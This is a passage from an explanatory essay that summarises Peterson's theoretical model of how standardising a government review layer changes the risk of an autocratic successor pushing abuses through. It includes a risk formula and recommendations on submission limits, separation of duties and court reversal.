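With invented values of N = 50, M = 20 and q = 0.001, this is about 63%. If the rules allow only two versions of each measure, it falls to about 10%.

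The full model has a second route, open lawbreaking. With F₀ as the chance that this succeeds, the total risk under an autocratic successor is

F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + η × x × s.

x is how much of the government's work goes through the review layer, s is how standardised the layer is, and μ₀ and η depend on other safeguards. Standardisation makes open lawbreaking easier to detect, which lowers F₀, but it also raises μ because lessons from one attempt carry over to the next. The first rounds of standardisation may do more good than harm, but once most open abuses are easy to detect, further rounds can increase total risk.

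The result is theoretical, and Peterson doesn't estimate its quantities from data. He also accepts that clearer rules may shrink the grey area that conceals such measures, and that the danger disappears if the area shrinks fast enough. How much the argument matters for the grants office depends on the kind of rule. A rule that payments may go only to registered accounts works just as well when people know it, and the payment gate in the last section held even though its attacker received a reason for each refusal. It is much easier to learn to satisfy a rule that lets the director open a review if she gives an adequate reason.

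Peterson wants governments to keep records and review. He distinguishes records that help overseers, which always reduce risk in his model, from standard approval criteria that help insiders. He recommends limiting how many versions officials can submit, separating the people who review measures from those who carry them out, and giving courts and other bodies the means to reverse abuses quickly. The limits would also affect honest staff. If Ruiz can't find out why the system flagged her decision, or has used up her two attempts, she can't correct an ordinary mistake without asking someone else to step in.
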